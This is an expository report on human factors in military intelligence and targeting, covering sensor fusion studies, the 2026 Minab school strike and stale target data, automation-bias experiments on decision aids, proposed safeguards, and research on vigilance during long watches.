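Most fusion research measures the algorithm, and few experiments test how people read the result. Muller (2006), in *Cognitively-Engineered Multisensor Data Fusion Systems for Military Applications*, asked people to think aloud as they interpreted visible and infrared pictures of the same scene, and then built one model of what they did when calm and another for high stress. In the calm model, a person reviews each image, looks for differences from the previous ones and establishes the context. The high-stress model leaves out the last two steps. People take a snapshot of each image, pick out man-made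 objects and stop when the mental picture seems complete or something distracts them. If that is right, comparing the sources is one of the first steps people drop under pressure, which is a good argument for having software do it.

Muller then had 12 active-duty personnel with flight or simulator experience fly a simulated strike mission under threat from missiles and enemy aircraft. At four points on the route they had 30 seconds to judge a vehicle. Half saw separate images, and half saw the visible scene overlaid with colours showing heat.

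Across all targets, the fused images made no significant difference to speed, accuracy or confidence. Results for individual targets were mixed. With fused images, people found one hot vehicle faster in the widest view and identified another more accurately, but they took longer over a cold vehicle and were less confident about a third hot vehicle. With 12 such comparisons and a lenient significance threshold of 10%, about one significant difference would be expected by chance, and there were four. The group with the fused images had also received extra training in how the fusion worked.

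All six people who used the fused images said the system would make their job in the cockpit easier, but three of them also said the background distracted them. As with cues, operators' approval is weak evidence that a display helps them.

The image preparation shows how fusion can hide a conflict between sources. The visible and infrared pictures were taken at different times, so some vehicles appeared in only one of them. Muller edited those vehicles out by hand to make the pictures match, which was reasonable for a test of the display. In an operational system, a vehicle that appears in only one sensor's image may be the most important thing in the frame.

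Her study was about overlaid pictures, so it is not direct evidence about maps where one symbol stands for many reports. An actual strike gives a clearer example of what can happen with those maps.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, reports that at least 157 people were killed, the vast majority of them children. Iranian officials have reported at least 175 deaths. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that, by March, a US military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States struck the school by mistake.

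The building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The New York Times established from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances had been opened, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. People briefed on the findings told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still coded the building as military when it passed the data to US Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike.

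An analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

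The Decoder adds, citing The New York Times, that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence was already standing, so the imagery's age alone would not explain the error. Someone would also have had to see a walled-off building with its own entrances in the imagery and not check whether the label was still right.

The procedure allowed later chances to catch the error. Central Command officers are responsible for checking what the DIA sends them, and when its data are old, they are expected to verify the target against newer imagery. A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that once a building is in the database, it may not be reviewed again until someone considers striking it. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans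 — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human reviewers would normally look again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw an anomaly, they would send the target for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison, or whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence.

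In October, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon investigation, citing officials who knew its findings. According to The New Indian Express's retelling, the target passed review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders, and confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and it did not review the site. The planners had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

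If the many reviewers who agreed all started from the same database entry, their agreement was closer to one report counted several times than to strong evidence. Another reviewer's agreement adds a likelihood ratio well above 1 only if that reviewer has something other than the entry to examine. Public sources could have supplied it. A Reuters investigation, reprinted in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had a website and years of online presence.

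### What the software was expected to catch

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to officials in Bloomberg's account, some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System (MSS) and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

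Both statements can be true. If MSS did not check the age of target records, it did not malfunction when an old one went through, and staff could still have believed that it made such a check. This differs from ordinary automation complacency, in which people check a working aid too seldom, because staff reportedly assumed that MSS performed a check that, according to its maker, was not one of its functions. Even a working consistency check could not have used the 2019 note unless someone had connected the tool that contained it.

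The former officials who spoke to Albergotti blame the people who gather intelligence and build target lists over years. Serving officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since comparing images or doing a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible, but nobody has published a test of how many such sites software would find or how many real bases it would wrongly flag as doubtful.

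None of these accounts establishes that AI chose the school as a target. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes, citing The New York Times, that the attack may not have involved the Claude-powered part of Maven. The best-supported reading is that an outdated human classification entered a fast process in which some people thought the software checked for outdated classifications. On that reading, the disagreement over whether to blame humans or AI is partly about wording, because relying on a check that doesn't exist is a human failure that the software's design can encourage or prevent.

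Some of the evidence also shares a source, because The New Indian Express, Hindustan Times and Zee News all retell Bloomberg's reporting. Their agreement therefore adds almost nothing to it. Bloomberg relies on anonymous officials describing a document the public can't read. In mid-October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon's official position was that it was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release. The House version would require it to go to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion.

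The legal questions are also open. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Hindustan Times reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab school strike was a war crime. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

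Stale target data were a problem long before Maven. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the building for the headquarters of an arms agency. According to the New York Times, military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin.

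### Checks against stale and conflicting data

The simplest remedy is to give each label an expiry date. To set one, a team needs a rough idea of how fast the labelled facts change. If 2% of military buildings in a country change use each year, about 13% of their labels will be wrong after seven years. If the team will accept no more than 1%, a label should expire after six months. That period should start from the last observation that supports the label, and editing the record should not restart it.

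An expired label should block the nomination until someone renews it. At 15 minutes per target, renewing the labels for 1,000 targets takes 250 hours, or an eight-hour shift for about 31 analysts. Under pressure, people will be tempted to renew in bulk. The system can make this harder by requiring an image newer than the last one and showing the two side by side, so that a new wall or gate stands out.

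Conflict flags direct the same effort to fewer targets. Software compares the label with recent imagery, other databases and public sources such as online maps, and marks any mismatch for a person to resolve. Suppose five of the 1,000 labels are wrong, and the check catches 90% of wrong labels and questions 5% of correct ones. It raises about 54 flags, of which four or five are right, and reviewing them takes under 14 hours. That workload is manageable, but there is an even chance or a little less that at least one wrong label gets through unflagged, so the flags can't replace expiry dates. Zee News reports that Palantir has since given MSS tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that a person familiar with them said they had already found some anomalies. Outsiders can't judge how well the tools work without knowing how many false flags they raise and how many known errors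 they miss.

The software can only compare and flag records it can reach, so analysts' corrections must also reach the source. When an analyst notes that a barracks has become a school, the system should write the note to the authoritative database as well as to the tool she is using, then use provenance to find every target folder and map symbol derived from the old entry. Letting any note overwrite the database would be risky, because a mistaken or planted correction could remove a real launcher from it. It would be safer for the note to immediately mark the entry as disputed and stop new nominations from it, and for a named owner to have to settle the dispute by a deadline.

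A supervisor can test the whole path with a dummy site by entering a correction in her analysts' least-used tool and timing how long it takes to appear on the target list.

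## Recommending an action

Once a symbol is on the map, software can report a state ("two vehicles, probably launchers") or propose an action ("move the drone here", "nominate this object"). An analyst can check a report against the image, but to check a proposal she also has to know what goal the software was given, which alternatives it compared and which outcomes it penalized. Experiments since 1990 suggest that wrong proposals do more damage than wrong reports. But correct proposals save time, and operators who reject them also make serious errors.

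### From "probably a launcher" to "nominate it"

Suppose fusion gives a vehicle a 67% probability of being hostile. Whether that justifies an action depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as with alert thresholds. If missing a launcher is 20 times as bad as wasting a second look, any probability above about 5% justifies moving the drone. If nominating a civilian truck is ten times as bad as leaving a launcher alone, the threshold for nomination is 91%, so 67% is enough to move the drone but too low to nominate the vehicle.

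Every recommender contains a trade-off like this, even if nobody wrote it down. An officer who sees only "nominate" can't tell whether the software was nearly certain of the vehicle's identity or gave little weight to mistakes. Two officers can also agree on every fact about the vehicle and want different actions, perhaps because one knows that another unit needs the drone more.

On a screen, it can be hard to tell a description from a recommendation. A red symbol labelled "hostile" only describes an object's status, but if a team nominates everything red as a target, the label works as a recommendation. A supervisor can find out whether this is happening by checking how often operators do anything else after the label appears.

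### How software ranks the options

Recommenders usually work in two steps. They first remove options that break a fixed constraint, such as sending a drone without enough fuel to return. Then they score each remaining option on several factors, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results.

Suppose the brigade wants another look at the far bank, and three sensors meet the constraints. Each gets a score from 0 to 1 on speed, picture quality and how little its use would disturb other units. One set of weights is 50% for speed, 30% for quality and 20% for low disturbance. A second set swaps the weights for speed and quality.

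| Option | Speed | Quality | Low disturbance | Total, speed weighted most | Total, quality weighted most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Drone B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Radar satellite | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Drone A comes first with one set of weights and last with the other, although nothing about the sensors has changed. An overseer therefore needs to know who set the weights and for what purpose. She should also be able to see how close the totals are and which options the constraints removed. If someone entered too low a fuel level for a fourth drone, the constraints could exclude it from the table.

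Users of the Maven Smart System (MSS) compare weapons for a strike by time, distance and fuel. These factors measure how easily a weapon can reach the target, so a well-ranked list of weapons is no evidence that the target has been identified correctly.

CSIS quotes an assessment that, in Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using MSS matched the performance of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000 staff. Even if the comparison is loose, the reduction in staff is very large, and it leaves far fewer people who could notice that a proposal is wrong.

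An analyst can ask a language model for a proposal in ordinary words. In a notional Palantir demonstration from 2023, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives several courses of action and carries parts of the plan forward from the same interface. A March 2026 Palantir post describes an assistant that takes in detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps.

An inspector can read the weights in a scoring table, but a language model's paragraph may mix facts, guesses and advice without scoring any option. A team can ask for the facts and the advice in separate fields. It can also reword the question and compare the answers, since advice that changes with the wording deserves little trust. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), writing for the US Army Research Laboratory, expect future systems to generate many courses of action rapidly. Having many proposals doesn't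 solve the problem, though, because they may all be versions of the same plan.

### Experiments on the two kinds of aid

William Crocoll and Bruce Coury ran an early comparison in 1990. Participants in a simulated air-defence task identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. One group received the aircraft's status, another a recommended action, and a third both. All three groups benefited about equally when the aid was right, but the two that received a recommendation did worse than the status-only group when it was wrong.

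Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published a more detailed test in 2007. In a simulated command task, eighteen people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. One aid organised the relevant information and left the choice to them. Three others gave decision advice, ranging from a list of the possible pairings to a single best one. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

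People decided faster with correct advice of any kind than without an aid. When the aids were 80% reliable, wrong output from any of the three forms of decision advice reduced accuracy more than wrong output from the information aid. When the aids were 60% reliable, wrong output reduced accuracy for both kinds of aid. The information aid's advantage therefore appeared with the more reliable software, which a military would be more likely to field.

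A proposal can still give better results than a report of state if the software is reliable enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that operators with a proposal are right 95% of the time when it is correct and 50% when it is wrong, while operators with a report are right 90% and 75% of the time in the same two cases. The proposal then gives better results on average if the aids are right in more than about 83% of cases. At 95% reliability, operators make about 73 errors in 1,000 decisions with the proposal and 108 with the report. But about 25 of the 73 come from wrong advice, compared with about 13 of the 108. If the software's errors are much more harmful than the operators' own, the report may still be the better choice.

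Experienced operators also perform worse with imperfect aids. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but performed significantly worse when the automation was imperfect.

In a 2004 paper on automation bias in aids for urgent decisions, such as retargeting missiles in flight, Mary Cummings argued that people tend to disregard contrary information, or not look for it, once a computer has produced a solution they take to be correct. Proposals might be riskier for this reason. An officer who reads "probably a launcher" still has to decide what to do and may go back to the image first, while one who reads "nominate this object" can finish the task without looking at the image again.

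Leaving the last step to a person seems to have some value. In an experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this arrangement than under full automation. The result supports keeping a person involved for performance as well as ethical reasons, but it doesn't show that the pilots would have caught a wrong identification. Madison and colleagues point out that pressing a button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, falls short of what advocates of meaningful human control require.

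### Eighteen experiments taken together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted an aid as more automated if it covered a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action, or took over more of a given stage. They calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings match. With three aids, there are three pairs to compare. Tau is +1 if performance improves with automation in all three pairs, −1 if it worsens in all three, and +0.33 if it improves in two and worsens in one.

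When the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance (an average tau of +0.51 across 16 experiments). When it failed and operators had to take over, those who had used more automation tended to do worse (an average tau of −0.34 across nine experiments). There was weaker evidence that workload and situation awareness both fell as automation increased.

The best-known finding comes from the six experiments comparing aids that only analyse information with aids that also take over some or all of the choice of action. The averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that operators are much more vulnerable to failures once software takes over any of the choice, and suggested that choosing for oneself helps keep a person aware of the situation.

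The −0.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, because the others contributed no result for performance after a breakdown, and Manzey and Onnasch worked on both. Tau records only the order of the results, so a small but statistically significant drop counts as much as a collapse. In these experiments, "breakdown" meant that the aid stopped working and the operator went back to doing the task by hand. The meta-analysis treated following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, not as part of this measure. The experiments by Crocoll and Coury and by Rovira and colleagues are more relevant to a team that worries about a confident wrong nomination.

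Researchers also disagree about how far such averages apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use them to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that their parts don't reveal. They would rather derive design principles from observations of complex work. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the model of stages and levels and argues that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can answer some criticism of its usefulness in design.

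An ISR operations floor, with its many feeds, chat windows and changing priorities, is the kind of setting Jamieson and Skraaning have in mind. The direction of the effect is plausible there, since several experiments on different tasks found the same direction. Its size is unknown, so a supervisor would have to measure it with her own crews.

### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

Accepting wrong information from a machine and disregarding correct information have both contributed to deaths, although experiments on wrong advice can make rejecting advice look safe. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people in total. Faulty tracking and identification by the Patriot air-defence system contributed to both, and established practice had favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down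 an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The system was displaying data rather than giving advice, but correct information from a machine does not help if the crew acts on something else.

Horowitz and Kahn studied both tendencies in a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. Respondents had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds per aircraft and the pictures hid some or all of its features.

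In most rounds, respondents gave an answer, then saw advice and could change it. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whom the survey described as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

Respondents least familiar with AI changed their answers after AI advice 19% of the time. The rate peaked at 29% among people with more familiarity and fell to 22% among the most familiar. The rate followed a similar pattern across an overall index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, rising from 20% to 25% and then falling to 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among people who know very little about it, over-reliance among those who know a little and better judgement among those who know a lot.

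The bend in the curve is interesting, but few respondents fall on the right-hand side. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached 0.86, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The rate at which people change their answers is also hard to interpret, because a low rate may mean that they reject sound advice or that they recognize unsound advice.

A separate analysis in the same study tells us more about judgement. It compared how often respondents who had done badly in practice switched from a wrong answer to a right one with how often they did the reverse. About half of these switches were improvements among respondents with little AI background, which is no better than chance, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. If that holds for military staff, teaching operators about AI could help them choose which advice to follow, rather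 than just making them trust it more or less.

Self-confidence also affected whether people took advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Relying less on advice after a high score is sensible if practice scores reflect skill, but the average score was 2.65 out of five on a two-choice question, barely better than guessing. Respondents followed human analysts more often than AI when the survey described the adviser as fully trained, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was described as still in training.

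The respondents were members of the public answering a survey, without an analyst's training or responsibility. Horowitz and Kahn argue there is no reason to expect military personnel to differ on this task. That is doubtful for an analyst who has spent years looking at these objects and has seen the aid make mistakes.

### What rejected advice costs

To see whether people are using advice well, a supervisor has to know who was right when the operator and the aid disagreed. Suppose an analyst working alone is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, the aid is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the results would be as follows.

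| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right at first | 72 | 8 |
| Analyst wrong at first | 18 | 2 |

She and the aid disagree in 26 cases. In 18 of these, keeping her own answer is an error of under-use, and in the other eight, switching is an error of over-use. If she always keeps her own answer, she makes 20 errors, twice as many as if she always followed the aid. The extra errors could include failures to warn the brigade about launchers.

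In the survey, respondents changed 23% of their answers. If half the advice was correct, about half of it would have contradicted the first answer, so respondents would have switched in roughly 46% of disagreements. An analyst in the example who switched at that rate, but could not tell good advice from bad, would make about 15 errors in 100 cases, more than the aid alone but fewer than an analyst who ignored it.

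Operators may reject advice because they have seen it fail. Rovira and Parasuraman found that controllers who had worked with the imperfect aid felt more confident about managing without it. This reaction is reasonable if the aid is poor, but it can persist after the fault is gone. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which distrust grew after a failure even when the system was normally very reliable. They also cite a 2022 study by Chong and others in which people blamed themselves for an AI's errors and kept relying on it.

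Rejections leave less evidence than acceptances. An investigation may follow if an officer accepts a bad nomination, but rejecting a good one just leaves the launcher off the list. As with discarded images, a team can audit a random sample of the rejections. Those that prove correct show what information the recommender lacks.

### Offering several options

The simplest safeguard is to show several options instead of one. This helps if the best option is often second or third on the software's list and the operator can recognise it. Suppose the top option is best in 90% of cases and one of the top three is best in 97%. An operator who always takes the top option is right 90% of the time. To do better with a shortlist of three, she has to pick the best option in more than about 93% of the cases where the shortlist includes it (0.90 / 0.97). An operator without the time or the data to compare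 options could easily do worse.

The 2007 command experiment gives little reason to expect a list of options to protect much against wrong advice, which reduced accuracy with all three forms of decision advice. A list is more useful if its options differ in kind, such as sending a drone, using a satellite and waiting for a patrol. It should also include doing nothing, because a list of three ways to strike an object omits the option not to strike it.

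### Recording the operator's judgement first

As with cues on stored images, the software can withhold its recommendation until the operator has recorded her own judgement. The team can then use disagreements to identify the cases that need more attention. In the example of 100 cases, the analyst and the aid agree 74 times, and they are right in 72 of those, or 97%. If a third person then examines the 26 disagreements and settles nine out of ten correctly, the team makes about five errors in total, half as many as the aid alone.

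The procedure after a disagreement matters because an analyst who is only given the option of changing her answer may keep the one she has already committed to. In the calculation based on the survey's switching rate, she made more errors than the aid. The survey can't show whether recording an answer before seeing the advice helps, because every respondent did so.

The gain also shrinks if the analyst and the aid make the same errors. When a decoy fools both, their answers match, so nobody checks again.

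### Criticising the operator's plan

With a critiquing aid, the operator makes a plan first, and the software responds only if it finds a fault or a clearly better option. If she sends Drone A to the far bank, the aid might warn that cloud will block the drone's camera by the time it arrives. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air-power centre, recommends this approach, along with what-if questions and contingency planning, to keep operators engaged and reduce automation bias. It bases this recommendation on design principles rather than experimental results.

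Critiquing keeps the choice with the person, so it avoids the step at which Onnasch and colleagues found the largest losses. It also takes little attention when the plan is sound. But operators may take the absence of criticism as approval and plan less carefully, just as they can stop checking images in which a detector has drawn no boxes. The screen should therefore list what the aid checked, so that operators don't take the absence of a warning about cloud as confirmation that the building is still a barracks. Operators will also learn to dismiss the aid if it objects to every small inefficiency.

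### Asking for reasons

Some teams may prefer to let the software propose first and require the operator to state why she accepts the proposal. The Army already uses a similar check between commanders and subordinates. Madison and colleagues describe the confirmation brief, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and the back brief, in which they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out. A commander who hears the plan in the subordinate's own words can catch a misunderstanding that a simple acknowledgment would have hidden.

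A text box is a weaker test because nobody asks a follow-up question. After a few shifts, operators will probably paste in "concur with system assessment". The requirement is more useful if the reason must cite something other than the recommendation, such as the date of the latest image and a feature visible in it. At Minab, a reviewer with that instruction might have had to explain the painted walls and the sports field. Rejections should also require a reason, because requiring extra typing only for acceptance encourages operators to reject good advice.

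### Choosing when advice appears

An aid can also stay off until the operator needs it. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested this with a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants identified targets from a drone, guided a ground robot, answered messages and watched a map for icons that moved. They worked without an aid, with a target-recognition aid that was always on, or with one that came on only when they noticed too few of the icons that moved. Both aids improved participants' change detection and situation awareness and reduced their workload. The aid that came on only when needed improved change detection and reduced workload more than the one that was always on.

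The aid identified targets and didn't choose actions, so the result may not apply to recommendations. The trigger also depended on an exact record of events, as in the convoy study, and a real map can't provide one.

An officer who closes a pop-up recommendation could also miss an enemy unit that moves on the map at that moment. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Paula Durlach in which people watched a military map for icons that changed position. They detected 79% of the changes normally, but only 37% when a distracting event, such as a window closing, happened at the same time. Showing recommendations in a fixed panel beside the map, and leaving a mark on any icon that has moved, would reduce this risk.

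### What the safeguards cost

The time each safeguard takes depends on the task. The table is based on an assumed 200 recommendations in a shift, with disagreements in 26% of cases. It allows five seconds to read each option, 20 seconds to form a judgement without help, 15 seconds to write a reason and 30 seconds to settle each disagreement. It compares each safeguard with reading a single recommendation and accepting it.

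| Safeguard | Extra time per shift | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three options instead of one | 33 minutes | In Rovira's 2007 experiment, wrong advice still did harm in every form |
| Operator's judgement first | 93 minutes | Horowitz and Kahn used it for everyone, so it had no comparison group |
| Criticism of the operator's plan | about 80 minutes | JAPCC gives an argument, without a test |
| Written reason for each acceptance | 50 minutes | It resembles the Army's back brief, described by Madison and colleagues without a measurement |

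None of these entries is strong evidence that the safeguard works for ISR. Recording a judgement first seems to have the strongest case of the four, because it also records how well the operators and the aid each perform. It would take about nine minutes a shift if applied to a random tenth of the recommendations. A team could then require it for every target nomination and omit it for routine camera movements.

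The same distinction applies to what the software does when the operator doesn't respond to a recommendation. It can wait for approval (management by consent, level five on the scale described earlier) or act unless the operator vetoes it (management by exception, level six). JAPCC favours consent except when there is almost no time to decide. Suppose an operator doesn't get to 20 recommendations in a busy hour, and 18 of them are right. Under consent, the software takes none of the 20 actions, so it loses 18 good ones and avoids two bad ones. Under exception, it takes all 20. For pointing a camera, losing 18 useful looks is worse than making two pointless ones. For nominations, two wrong ones could kill people, so the software should let an unanswered nomination expire and log it as unreviewed.

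## Staying attentive through a long watch

Every check described so far depends on the analyst still paying attention in the third hour of her shift, which training and motivation don't guarantee. In the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and they overlooked blips on their screens more often the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

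### The clock test

In a test Mackworth published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer step round a blank dial once a second and pressed a key when it jumped two steps instead of one. The double steps came 12 times each half hour. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews, accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly, a pattern researchers call the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments found that the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Shortening a shift from eight hours to six will therefore do little to prevent it, though it may reduce tiredness.

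Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on results could reduce or remove it, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

ISR analysts often watch several sources at once, and studies of that situation conflict. When Harry Jerison gave people three displays instead of one, their detection began to fall from the first signal. Jack Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, but people missed many signals throughout. If a supervisor's chart shows a steady detection rate, the crew may still have been missing targets from the start.

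### What changes when detections fall

An analyst who reports fewer vehicles after an hour may have become more cautious, less able to tell vehicles from background, or less likely to be looking at all. Her false alarm rate helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose she at first reports 85% of the vehicles and raises a false alarm on 2% of empty scenes, but an hour later reports only 70% of the vehicles.

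| What changed | Vehicles reported | False alarms per 1,000 empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 85% | 20 |
| She demands stronger evidence | 70% | 5 |
| She sees the difference less well | 70% | 20 |
| She isn't looking 18% of the time | 70% | 16 |

An analyst who has become more cautious about reporting targets may need a reminder of how common real ones are. One who can't tell targets from other objects needs a clearer picture, and one who isn't looking needs a rest or something to do. But a supervisor would need thousands of scenes to tell 20 false alarms from 16 with any confidence.

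Researchers have argued since 1963 about which change matters most. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, concluded in 1977 that growing caution almost always explained at least part of the decline and often all of it. Judi See and others reported in a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions that sensitivity also fell in the vast majority of them. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further. Growing caution then reduces only the hits, and the usual formulas wrongly show a loss of sensitivity. According to the 2025 review, this can happen, but it is wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls. McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signal in a 2021 experiment to avoid this problem, and found evidence of all three changes.

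Raja Parasuraman's work in the 1970s suggested that sensitivity falls mainly when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. See's meta-analysis found a more complicated pattern, but software can at least reduce how much an image analyst has to remember. If she has to notice that a truck has moved since the last pass, the software can show the earlier image beside the new one.

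### Exhaustion or boredom

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that watching for rare signals is hard, stressful mental work, and that attention declines because the work uses up limited mental resources faster than they recover. Grier (2003) had made a similar case against the rival view that people stop attending because the task is dull and they settle into a mindless routine.

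The two accounts make different predictions about a video analyst. If watching exhausts her, a crowded market should wear her down faster than an empty road, and a break spent watching something else shouldn't help her recover. If she is bored, the empty road should be worse, and almost any change of activity should help.

Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested the effect of a break on 266 students. Small ovals flashed on a screen every 1.2 seconds, and the students pressed a key for those 25 mm from the centre but not for those 20 mm away. After nearly two minutes, one group rested, one watched for a rare letter "O", and one carried on. All three groups then did the original task again. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, sensitivity rose from 0.915 to 0.931 in the group that had rested and fell by about 0.025 in the other two. Reactions slowed by 18 milliseconds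 after the rest, 33 after the letter task and 70 with no interruption.

This favours the exhaustion theory, since watching for letters was a change of activity but didn't restore detection. However, the experiment lasted only minutes, about one oval in five was a target, and the sensitivity measure can fall when people merely become more cautious. Exhaustion also doesn't easily explain why Mackworth's telephone call revived people without giving them much rest. The 2025 review concludes that each theory is partly right and that several causes often operate together. A proper rest should help under either theory, so a team can act without settling the argument.

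### Rare targets

People also miss rare targets even at the start of a watch. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures of jumbled objects for a tool, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner and to require stronger evidence before they report a target, and rest won't correct either habit.

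Some of these misses may come from pressing a key too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, presumably because they had been pressing "nothing there" too soon and noticed the mistake a moment later. But Wolfe's group showed in 2009 that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves. Letting an analyst go back one image takes almost no effort, so the option is worth having whichever result applies to launchers.

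A detector makes this problem worse because the targets it leaves for the analyst to find are rarer. In the earlier tile example, only about one unboxed tile in 2,500 contains a launcher when the detector is set to its high threshold. That is 25 times rarer than targets were in the lowest-prevalence condition of Wolfe's 2005 experiment. The remaining launchers are probably also harder to see than those the detector found.

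### When the aid seldom fails

The standard experiment on automation complacency is by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993). Participants in a flight simulation steered, managed fuel and monitored engine gauges. Software handled most of the gauge faults, and participants had to catch the rest. For some participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, at either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants using software with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures. Overall, they caught 33%, compared with 82% for those using software with varying reliability.

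The software's average error rate was the same in both groups, so it can't explain the difference. Poor eyesight or a lack of skill can't explain it either, because people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures. The steering and fuel tasks had drawn attention away from software that seemed to have become consistent. For an ISR team, the equivalent might be a detector that has performed the same way for weeks on an operations floor where chat messages arrive constantly.

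Even several failures an hour is far more than an analyst would see from a good detector. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore tested people with a single failure in a 30-minute session. Fewer people noticed the failure when they had other tasks to do, and fewer noticed it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. So complacency and the vigilance decrement can affect the same person at the same time.

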